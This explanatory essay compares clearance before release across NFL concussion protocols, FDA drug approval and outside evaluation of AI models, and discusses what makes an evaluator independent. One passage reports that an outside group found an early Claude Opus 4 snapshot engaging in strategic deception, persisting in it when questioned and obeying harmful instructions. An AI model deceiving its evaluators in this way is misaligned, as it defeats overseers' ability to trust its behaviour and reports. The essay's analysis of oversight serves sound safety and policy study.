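# Independent clearance before release, and how claims of outside approval are checked

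## What clearance is, and how it differs from testing, advice and certification

Clearance is the decision required before an athlete may return to play, a medicine may go on sale, or an AI model may be released to the public. The person or body with the power to make it is the gatekeeper. Gatekeepers normally want someone to examine the athlete, medicine or model first, often an outsider such as a doctor with no tie to the team or a research group that specialises in how AI models misbehave. Teams, drug companies and AI developers then tend to mention the outsider in public. These statements, called approval claims, can refer to anything from binding permission to a few days of testing whose results nobody had to act on.

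When a player in the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football, takes a blow to the head, a brain-injury doctor who belongs to neither team observes the team doctor's examination from the player's sideline. This doctor, called the unaffiliated neurotrauma consultant, may ask questions or run further tests, but does not decide whether the player goes back in. Under the concussion protocol that the NFL (2022) amended in October of that year, that decision remains "exclusively within the professional judgment" of the head team physician or a designated colleague. A consultant who disagrees gets a chance to explain why in private, and the team's physician then tells the player the outcome. The NFL's *RESOURCES PHS* page lists a later edition of the protocol, dated September 2024.

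A company seeking approval for a drug runs laboratory and animal tests, then trials in people, and sends the data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Approved Drugs* page, a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other scientists reviews the data and the proposed labeling, and the agency approves the drug for sale if its health benefits outweigh its known risks. The agency's drug center judges tests that the company ran or paid for and, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process* page, does not test the drugs itself.

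AI developers let two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, credits the two bodies with finding safety issues that developers then addressed before launch. The developers still decided whether to launch.

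The same roles recur in each case, though one body may hold several of them. The *party assessed* is the team, drug company or AI developer whose athlete, product or model is being examined. The *evaluator* examines it and reports a finding. The *gatekeeper* gives or refuses permission to go ahead. Others rely on the result but can rarely check it: the player and his family, patients, and the people and businesses who use a model. The FDA both evaluates and decides. On the NFL sideline, the team's own doctor decides, with a neutral evaluator present. An AI developer is both the party assessed and the gatekeeper, and has usually done most of the evaluating too.

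### Tests, evaluations, audits, certificates, advice and clearance

Standards bodies have defined some of these terms, although press releases seldom follow the definitions. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international glossary for checking things against requirements, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Counting a player's errors in a balance exercise is a test, and so is counting how often an AI model answers a set of dangerous questions.

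*Evaluation* is broader than testing. Brundage and colleagues use the term for any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of AI systems and of the organizations that operate them. A doctor evaluates the player by comparing his balance score with his preseason baseline, watching the video of the hit and asking about headaches. The balance test is one part of that evaluation.

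An *audit* needs requirements that were specified before it starts. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the auditor gathers information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far it fulfils those specified requirements. An open-ended search for bad behaviour in a model is not an audit in this sense, though it may be excellent work.

*Certification* is a third party's statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. ISO/IEC call the same statement a declaration when the provider makes it about its own product. The glossary also defines "decision" as the conclusion that the evidence does or does not show that the requirements are met, so a certifier can make a "decision" in this sense without having any say over what happens next.

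*Advice* is a recommendation about what to do, and the recipient may disregard it. *Clearance* is the permission itself.

| Activity | What it produces | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A measurement | No |
| Evaluation | A finding drawn from measurements and analysis | No |
| Audit | A finding on how far the object meets stated requirements | No |
| Certification | A third party's statement that the object meets them | Only if a law, contract or rule demands the certificate |
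| Advice | A recommendation | No |
| Clearance | Permission or refusal | Yes |

The "no" entries describe each activity taken alone. A rule can attach a consequence to a finding, which gives the finding some of the force of a refusal. The NFL's "no-go" signs are an example. If a neutral observer or a member of the team's medical staff sees a player lose consciousness or show confusion, amnesia or ataxia, the player may not return that day under any circumstances. The NFL added ataxia, an abnormality of balance, coordination or speech with a neurological cause, in October 2022. Healio (2022) reported that a diagnosis of ataxia by any club or neutral physician applying the protocol is enough to keep the player out.

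The wording that ataxia replaced shows how much such a clause can matter. The edition that the NFL (2022) issued that August instead listed "gross motor instability", which counted only if the club's medical staff, in consultation with the sideline consultant, judged that it had no orthopedic cause. A neutral doctor who saw a player stumble could therefore only advise the club in August, but by October could rule the player out for the rest of the game by diagnosing ataxia.

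### Independence is one thing, the power to refuse another

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organization. The definition does not give the independent party authority over anyone else. This is easy to miss because the best-known outside approvals, such as the FDA's, combine independence with authority.

Independence and the power to refuse clearance do not always go together. The NFL's sideline consultant is a neutral evaluator, meaning someone appointed by, and answerable to, a body that the party assessed does not control. A league committee appoints the consultants in consultation with the players' union, and the league's chief medical officer and the union's medical director both approve them. But unless a player shows one of the no-go signs, the consultant can only argue against clearance, not refuse it. The arrangement in the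 National Hockey League is nearly the reverse, because the club's own doctor can refuse clearance. The NHLPA's *2024-25 Concussion Protocol* (2024) makes the club physician "solely responsible" for diagnosing a concussion and for determining when a player may return.

Football also offers a nearly controlled comparison between advice and clearance. Under the rules that the NFL (2020) amended that July, a player with a diagnosed concussion goes through five phases of recovery, and the club's physician clears him at the end. An independent neurological consultant must then examine him and confirm that the concussion has resolved before he can play. The rules let one person serve both as sideline consultant and as independent neurological consultant. A doctor with the same training and independence from the teams may therefore be an adviser on Sunday and hold a veto the following week, solely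 because the rules give the two roles different powers.

This kind of veto is narrower than the FDA's power, since the outsider can block a return but cannot order one over the club physician's objection. The power to block seems to be the part that matters for protecting the public.

An external evaluator is not always independent. If an external body acts on a provider's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC class its work as first-party, the same category as checks that providers carry out on themselves. Their example is a consultant who performs a company's internal audits. Being external or having a contract is therefore not enough to establish independence. A good deal depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the evaluator, and on who controls access and publication. ISO/IEC reserve "third party" for an evaluator who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the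 product. They give regulators who protect consumers as an example of bodies that represent user interests, so the FDA looks more like a second party than a third, though it still has the power to refuse clearance.

### Why anyone asks an outsider

The party being assessed usually knows the most about the case. The team doctor has seen the player all season, the drug company designed the trials, and the AI developer holds training records that nobody else has. But that party also stands to gain from a favourable answer, which is the main reason to bring in an outsider.

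Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why internal evaluation falls short. First, developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of what they build, and members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts. Second, the company that judges whether its model is too risky to release is also competing on capability and speed, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. More openness would help only partly, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so someone has to review them on the public's behalf. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI models and so have a stake in its conclusion, but the conflict of interest they describe would exist regardless of who pointed it out.

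The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practice of an industry body whose members build advanced models. It lists three uses for outsiders: to confirm that the developer's evaluations support its conclusions, to try different methods on the same question, and to supply expertise or labour that the developer lacks. None of these uses involves refusing a release. According to the report, outside work may complement internal processes but does not replace them, and developers engage assessors at the times and depths they think will yield useful results. The report does not cover audits or regulatory compliance.

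The NFL's doctors make a reasonable case for keeping the decision with insiders. A concussion can cause small changes in personality and behaviour, and the August 2022 protocol stresses the importance of a physician who knows the player. A neutral doctor who met him an hour before kickoff may miss those changes. Outside evaluators of AI have a similar handicap when the developer gives them little access. But insiders' ability to notice more is a stronger reason to involve them in the decision than to give them the only vote.

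Outsiders who cannot block a release can still be useful. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI and CAISI found issues that led to fixes, though neither institute made the decision to release. This arrangement works as long as the developer wants to fix the problems it is shown, so the power to refuse release matters when the developer does not.

### What clearance does not promise

Even a gatekeeper with both independence and power gives only a judgment, on stated evidence, at one time. Its scope is limited to the version, questions and conditions that the evaluation covered. The FDA says approval means that a drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended population. The review does not cover patients outside that population or risks that nobody has yet seen. In an older explanation, archived in 2012, the FDA conceded that "we often have to make a judgment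 call" however much data there is. Agency staff reconsider the questions as new safety information arrives, and the FDA tells patients that this monitoring continues for years after approval.

The evidence for an approved drug may also be weaker than the word "approved" suggests, and the amount can differ considerably between drugs. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on medicines, notes that a faster approval can rest on one clinical trial with confirmatory evidence, or on trials with surrogate endpoints. These endpoints are physical signs or laboratory findings considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit that the trial does not measure directly.

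The NFL acknowledged in its August 2022 protocol that a player may perform within normal limits on a sideline examination, or even better than his baseline, and still have a concussion. The signs can take minutes or hours to appear. The league therefore requires periodic checks on a player who returns to the game, and another examination the next day even if the first found nothing. The problem takes another form with AI models, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

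Clearance still has value. When the gatekeeper is independent, even a wrong clearance means that the party assessed first had to persuade somebody else, which isn't the case when a developer or a team clears its own model or player. But the independent gatekeeper was persuaded only about a particular version, on a particular body of evidence. A certificate is no stronger in this respect. ISO/IEC note that the assurance it conveys is not in itself a legal guarantee.

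### An evaluator says no, and the release goes ahead

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released a model named Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic disclosed in the card that an outside safety group had advised against deploying an early version of the model (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic had contracted the group, Apollo Research, to look for sabotage and related behaviour in an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes persisted in the deception when questioned afterwards. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, but still concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

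Anthropic said the results were largely, though not entirely, due to a severe fault in the snapshot, which readily obeyed harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It also pointed out that the test scenarios were artificial and that most included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic changed the model but had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Instead, it ran similar scenarios with its own automated tool and inferred from them that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again for the final version, but thought far worse of developers who admit no such risks.

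If the developer had published only the words "externally tested", the phrase would have been true of the snapshot under the definitions above, and it would have been just as true if Apollo had found nothing wrong. Apollo tested, evaluated and gave advice as a *commissioned evaluator*, one whom the assessed party chooses or pays, but the clearance came from Anthropic. Apollo measured tendencies and did not check the model against requirements set in advance, so its work was not an audit in the ISO/IEC sense, and it certified nothing.

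Changing a product in response to outside advice is reasonable, but here the outsider examined one version and the public received another. The NFL's recovery rules avoid this problem because the independent consultant examines the player after the club has cleared him, in the condition in which he will take the field. With Claude Opus 4, the developer did the last examination of this particular behaviour. A fair short description would be that Apollo tested an early version and advised against deploying it, and that Anthropic changed the model and checked the result itself. The system card contains all of that, while the two-word version would have included only the fact that an outsider had examined the model.

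## What makes an evaluator independent

Apollo's advice to Anthropic shows that an evaluator can give unwelcome news to the company that picked it. But when an evaluator finds nothing wrong, an outsider cannot tell whether the product is sound or the evaluator went easy on a client. Independence matters most then, and it depends on how much the company could have influenced the finding, whether or not it did.

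*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run the tests and keep repeating them over time. An evaluator who is completely free to publish may still rely on computing credits that a company can withdraw.

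### Six questions about control

Six questions cover most of the ways to distort a finding: who appoints the evaluator, who pays, who can dismiss the evaluator, who controls access, who controls publication, and whom the evaluator answers to.

The choice of evaluator can bias a finding even when no one is dishonest. Suppose three of ten qualified evaluators would pass a borderline model. If the evaluator is drawn by lot, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer knows the evaluators' habits and can choose among them, it passes every time. Letting a third party assign the evaluator guards against this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses private evaluators that a public authority would license or designate, and proposes that a committee with fixed terms oversee their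 assignments. A company could object by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not choose its own evaluator.

Payment tends to weaken an evaluator's independence gradually. Few clients would openly buy a particular result, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt this year, especially if that client supplies most of the evaluator's income. The contract may also be for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. NPR (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, also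 has a deal to promote business use of Anthropic's tools. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any finding was biased. The usual remedy is a compulsory fee that goes into a common pool, from which someone other than the client pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues also want the payment to be the same whatever the result. They rule out a bonus for finding more failures because it would bias findings against the client.

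The power to dismiss an evaluator can weaken the evaluator's independence even if nobody uses it. However carefully a league chose a sideline doctor, he would in effect work for the club if the club could send him home at half-time. Fixed terms help, as does requiring an outsider's consent to a removal. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has both. Kalkar and colleagues explain that a trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and that trustees with fixed terms must agree before a contract ends. But the trust, which initially received $130 million over six years, depends wholly on Meta for further funding. Meta could therefore let the whole board run out of money, even though it cannot easily remove a troublesome member.

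An evaluator can be right about everything it saw and still be wrong about the product if the party being assessed decides which version, records and staff it sees, and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but had only four, according to NPR. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations of AI, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

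Talking to staff is another kind of access. CNBC (2026), in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed the pair's account and said all three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

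The obvious way to secure an evaluator's access to information is a legal right to it, with an arbitrator to settle disputes about what the evaluator needs. That right has to cover whoever holds the information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditors asked the unemployment insurance agency for data about its automated system. The agency relied on an outside developer for such requests and failed to supply credible, complete and timely data, which hindered later audits. A narrow brief can limit an evaluator much as withheld information does, even when someone other than the party assessed sets it. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

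A developer that controls publication can change what others learn without changing any finding. If it commissions four evaluations and can withhold any of them, it may publish only the most favorable and truthfully call it an outside assessment. An evaluator therefore needs the right to publish whatever the result. The developer can still have a chance to correct errors and protect trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

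Finally, if only the client judges the evaluator's work, a good evaluation is one that the client likes. An outside body could inspect the work instead. Kalkar and colleagues borrow a method from the US body that oversees company auditors. Inspectors would examine a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. They could order new analysis at the evaluator's expense, or stop giving it assignments. Inspection would also catch work that is careless rather than meant to please a client.

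Good answers to five of these questions do not necessarily make up for a bad answer to the sixth. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that control over the design without control over the computers, data, funding and model access gave at most partial independence. In a 2025 international exercise they also describe, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows Kenya running the models. The result for the twelve projects is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, and the sample is small. But it fits the general pattern that freedom to design a test is of little use if someone else can prevent the test from running.

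Outsiders often cannot answer the six questions for AI models. Developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms.

### Financial independence and independence of mind

Even if contracts and laws settle all six questions, the evaluator may still want a particular answer. Independence of mind means having no such preference, or at least being able to keep it from deciding the finding.

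Some evaluators have a personal financial interest in the result, separate from their organization's income. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some people with the skills to assess AI will come from AI companies and will usually have to hold their shares for a time before selling. This is probably the easiest conflict to deal with, because people can declare their shares and step aside. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own part of it.

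Hopes of a future job are harder to declare. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1 because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In his invented example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times the evaluator's current salary during the evaluation. He also says the standard cannot address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work in either direction, which would delay the reward for leniency but not remove it.

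Evaluators can have friendships and beliefs in common with AI company employees even when no money is involved. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology on the "cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and these employees, who often have similar ideas about the risks. The fear is that they form a "monoculture" whose members all overlook the same things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces overlapping careers, boards and donors among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. This overlap makes agreement between the groups weaker evidence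 than agreement between unconnected groups, although his posts are polemical and a shared donor does not prove that anyone softened a finding.

An evaluator's existing opinions can bias a finding towards refusal as well as approval. A neurologist who thinks football is too dangerous for anyone may keep recovered players off the field, and an evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may read too much into an ambiguous test. Requiring evaluators to have no opinions would exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject. Kalkar and colleagues ask instead that opinions not settle the finding in advance. They compare the problem to forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. One safeguard is to record the questions and methods before testing starts and document any later change. It might also help to appoint two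 evaluators who expect opposite results, although this would cost more.

Disclosure and stepping aside do less about political and ideological conflicts, which are hard even to identify, and Kalkar and colleagues leave them largely to further research. Discussions of independence spend so much time on money and contracts partly because an outsider can check who pays an evaluator but not what the evaluator hopes to find. Financial independence does not guarantee an honest finding, and some evaluators without it are honest.

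### Four invented arrangements

Four imaginary arrangements put some strain on the definition of a neutral evaluator, which rules out control only by the party assessed.

- A league assigns a neurologist to a club, and the club must pay her a fixed fee.
- An AI developer invites a university lab to test a model, and pays it nothing.
- A government laboratory tests a model that its minister wants released.
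- A public body appoints a reviewer for a new medicine and pays him from a common fund, but he sees only the trials that the drug company shows him.

| Question | Assigned neurologist | Invited lab | Government tester | Drug reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | League | Developer | Ministry | Public body |
| Who pays? | Club | University | Taxpayers | Common fund |
| Who can dismiss? | League | Developer, by ending access | Minister | Public body |
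| Who controls access? | League | Developer | Ministry, under a law | Drug company |
| Who controls publication? | League | University lab | Minister | Public body |
| To whom does the evaluator answer? | League | University | Minister | Public body |

The neurologist is independent of the club even though its money pays for her work, because she gets the same fee whatever she finds. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms and can require an outside review of one. Either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. When the regulator appoints, the firm pays for the review without choosing who does it. User fees for drug reviews separate payment from choice in the same way. The neurologist's position still has a weakness, since a league is made up of its clubs. It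 would be stronger if the players' union also had a say in her appointment.

The invited lab takes no money from the developer, but still needs its permission to test the next model. METR, which says it does not take payment from AI companies, has acknowledged this sort of pressure. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, it said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". A commenter on Buck's forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* said that an evaluator who speaks up may lose access, while one who stays quiet to keep it becomes complicit. The lab is therefore a commissioned evaluator even though it is unpaid. That is no reason to dismiss its work, especially if it can publish freely, but the developer has means of influence other than a fee.

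The government tester counts as neutral under the definition because the developer does not control the ministry. Yet the minister can influence the finding by dismissing the tester or delaying the report. The definition therefore needs to rule out control by anyone with a stake in the result, not only by the party assessed. A fixed term for the head of the laboratory and a right to publish without the minister's approval would help.

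The drug reviewer has no reason to favour the company, and nobody is pressuring him. But if the company ran five trials and showed him only the best three, he could review those three scrupulously and still reach the wrong conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of such work as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction in its title. The reviewer is independent but badly informed, and he should be free to report that the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise the company could gain by withholding the other two trials.

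### The argument for a separate body

Several proposals would make evaluators answer to a body that neither they nor the party assessed control. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, wants such a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The argument for a separate body has five premises:

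1. The party assessed gains from a favourable finding.
2. Whoever controls appointment, pay, dismissal, access, publication or the judging of the evaluator's work can bend the finding.
3. People who rely on the finding usually cannot tell from reading it whether someone has bent it.
4. A promise by the party assessed not to use its control is insufficient, because it may break the promise when a bad finding would be most costly.
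5. The evaluator cannot hold all the control either, since nobody would then check the evaluator.

If all five are true, someone other than the evaluator and the party assessed has to hold at least some of the control.

One objection to a strict ban on past ties is that it could leave very few qualified evaluators, because the people who know enough to evaluate a product are mostly insiders. A commentary in Fortune (2026), written in support of a US bill on independent verification, accepts that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build the models. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the careers of people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, put the whole field at a few dozen organizations worldwide.

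This is a serious objection to strict rules about who may evaluate, but a weaker one to rules about whom evaluators answer to. A former employee of an AI company can work for an outside body, sell her shares and stay away from her old employer's models. The Fortune commentary also predicts that compulsory verification will attract engineers and researchers to the field, which seems plausible but has not happened yet. The harder problem is that the outside body needs its own experts, because inspectors who cannot follow the technical work will end up checking paperwork.

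Others would rely on reputation to keep private evaluators honest. An evaluator that keeps approving dangerous products should lose the public's trust, and then its clients. Some history supports this view. Koivula and Tlaie write that a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, and more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect boilers. That association was the beginning of the TÜV inspection bodies, which now have a worldwide reputation. But it also insured the boilers, so it presumably had to pay when its inspectors missed something, and everyone notices when a boiler fails.

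Credit rating agencies worked under less helpful conditions before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. The agencies had reputations to lose, but the banks paid them, and the securities collapsed only after ratings had misled investors for years. Reputation seems to work best when failures are quick and easy to trace, and when the people they hurt choose the evaluator. A hidden fault in an AI model may take a long time to cause harm, and the evaluator's client is usually the developer. The fourth premise is therefore weaker for boilers than for advanced AI.

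The most difficult objection to relying on a single public body is that industry or politicians can influence it too. That could distort every finding, whereas a company that wins over one private evaluator still faces the others. Secrecy makes such influence harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the US government's confidential framework for evaluating advanced AI would hide the criteria and that nobody outside knew who the evaluators were. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. Under such a framework, the public could not verify a government evaluator's independence from developers, even if that independence were complete.

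Kalkar and colleagues would reduce this danger by dividing the work among separate bodies. The body that decides who may evaluate would not conduct evaluations. It would not have to be part of government, and their example is ABET, a US nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees using published criteria, expert review and an appeals process. A separately governed fund would assign and pay the evaluators, and a different authority would settle disputes over access. One difficulty is that many of these bodies do not yet exist, and each would need competent staff. They would also need oversight, as would anyone appointed to oversee them, so eventually the check has to come from published reasons and findings that journalists, researchers and rival evaluators can examine.

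None of these objections affects the first or third premise. The second still holds as a claim about what control makes possible. The fourth holds wherever failures are slow or hard to trace, which includes much of medicine and probably most of advanced AI. The fifth also holds, but it supports dividing control rather than giving it to one powerful agency. There is therefore a strong case for a separate body, but not for a single public one. The premises also don't establish how often the power to choose and pay an evaluator changes a finding, and the value of taking that power away depends a good deal on this.

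## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Researchers have usually found that who chooses or pays an evaluator affects the findings, but the size of the effect varies widely. Among pollution auditors in one Indian state, it was so large that a clean report meant little, while in some laboratory studies of expert witnesses it was hard to detect at all. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

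### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial in Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and waste water, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. The auditor is therefore a commissioned evaluator, and the regulator is the gatekeeper because it can close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

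Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the prices were consistent with this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules. Under these rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings were. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. Auditors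 whose readings differed most from the repeat readings got 35,000 rupees, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the same colleges took repeat readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The repeat readings make it very hard to believe that the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit because plants were aiming to comply as cheaply as possible.

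Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same season, and they too reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The improvement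 came from the worst polluters, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

The trial cannot show how much of this came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. The new rules changed several things at once: who chose the auditors, who paid them and how much, and how closely their work was checked. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably not work alone. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. Even with checks, an auditor has a reason to be lenient if they need the plant's business next year, and a reason to skip sampling if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

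Two findings suggest that supervision accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, although this before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently had a repeat check became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected any checks. The central pool used money raised for the study, so the trial didn't test a compulsory fee on the party assessed, such as the one drug companies pay the FDA.

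The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges that repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Even so, the trial is unusually good evidence that the same evaluators can report much more honestly when someone changes the terms of their work.

### Experts who thought they were on one side

Some of the Gujarat auditors must have known their readings were false. Experts who try to be fair can also lean towards whoever hired them.

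Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers offered them free training in two standard tests of how dangerous an offender is, and in return the experts agreed to score case files for pay. A few weeks later each expert met a lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and gave a 15-minute talk suited to that side. The experts then scored the same offenders from the same files, for the same fee.

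Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the prosecution's experts averaged about three points more than the defence's on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist where a score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous. The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court might see them. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error would produce less than 3% of the time.

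Only four of the experts guessed the case was invented. When the researchers later sent them their scores, the experts still thought allegiance was a problem for other people. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Nobody in this experiment earned more by favouring a side, though an expert may have hoped for further work. The result therefore supports the idea that experts' sense of whose side they are on can distort a finding even without a bribe or a lenient temperament. Not every expert showed the bias, as Murrie cautions in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The experiment compared two opposing sides without a neutral group, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The lawyer's talk may also have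 influenced the experts more than who they believed was paying them.

In real cases, lawyers also choose their experts and will naturally prefer those who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that records of actual cases show partiality but not its cause. Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides themselves, so their experiment leaves out whatever bias lawyers add by choosing sympathetic experts.

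Later studies have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, recount that one research group produced the bias in mock experts by sending them letters from one side or the other, but a second group using the same materials could not reproduce it. In their own experiment, 159 people with training in judging witness statements, more than half of them still students, read a deliberately ambiguous file about alleged child sexual abuse. Each had first received a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court.

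Who had hired the participants did not have a statistically significant effect on how credible they found the allegations, but it did affect which evidence they picked out as important. Participants hired by the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegations than those hired by the victim's lawyer, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1. The court's experts fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The effect was small and only just statistically significant. German experts learn to rule out every other explanation before they believe a statement, which may have pushed all the credibility ratings so low that there was little room for a difference.

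Otzipka and Volbert also asked half the participants to list the competing explanations in a table and mark each piece of evidence for or against them, but this did not measurably reduce the bias. In follow-up experiments, the research group that had produced the bias with letters found that telling participants to consider evidence on both sides did not help either. These failures matter because a better method would be much easier to introduce than a change in who hires the experts.

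The 2013 experiment remains the better guide to working professionals, since its participants were experienced and thought the case was real. But the effect appears to depend on the task. It was weaker on the Static-99R, which according to Palo Alto University has more structure and needs less subjective judgment than the PCL-R. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes an experiment on child abuse cases. Despite the summary's title, the researchers concluded that allegiance affects experts sometimes but not always, and is more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. Experts on both sides recognized the faults when they were obvious.

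### Bond ratings and research ethics boards

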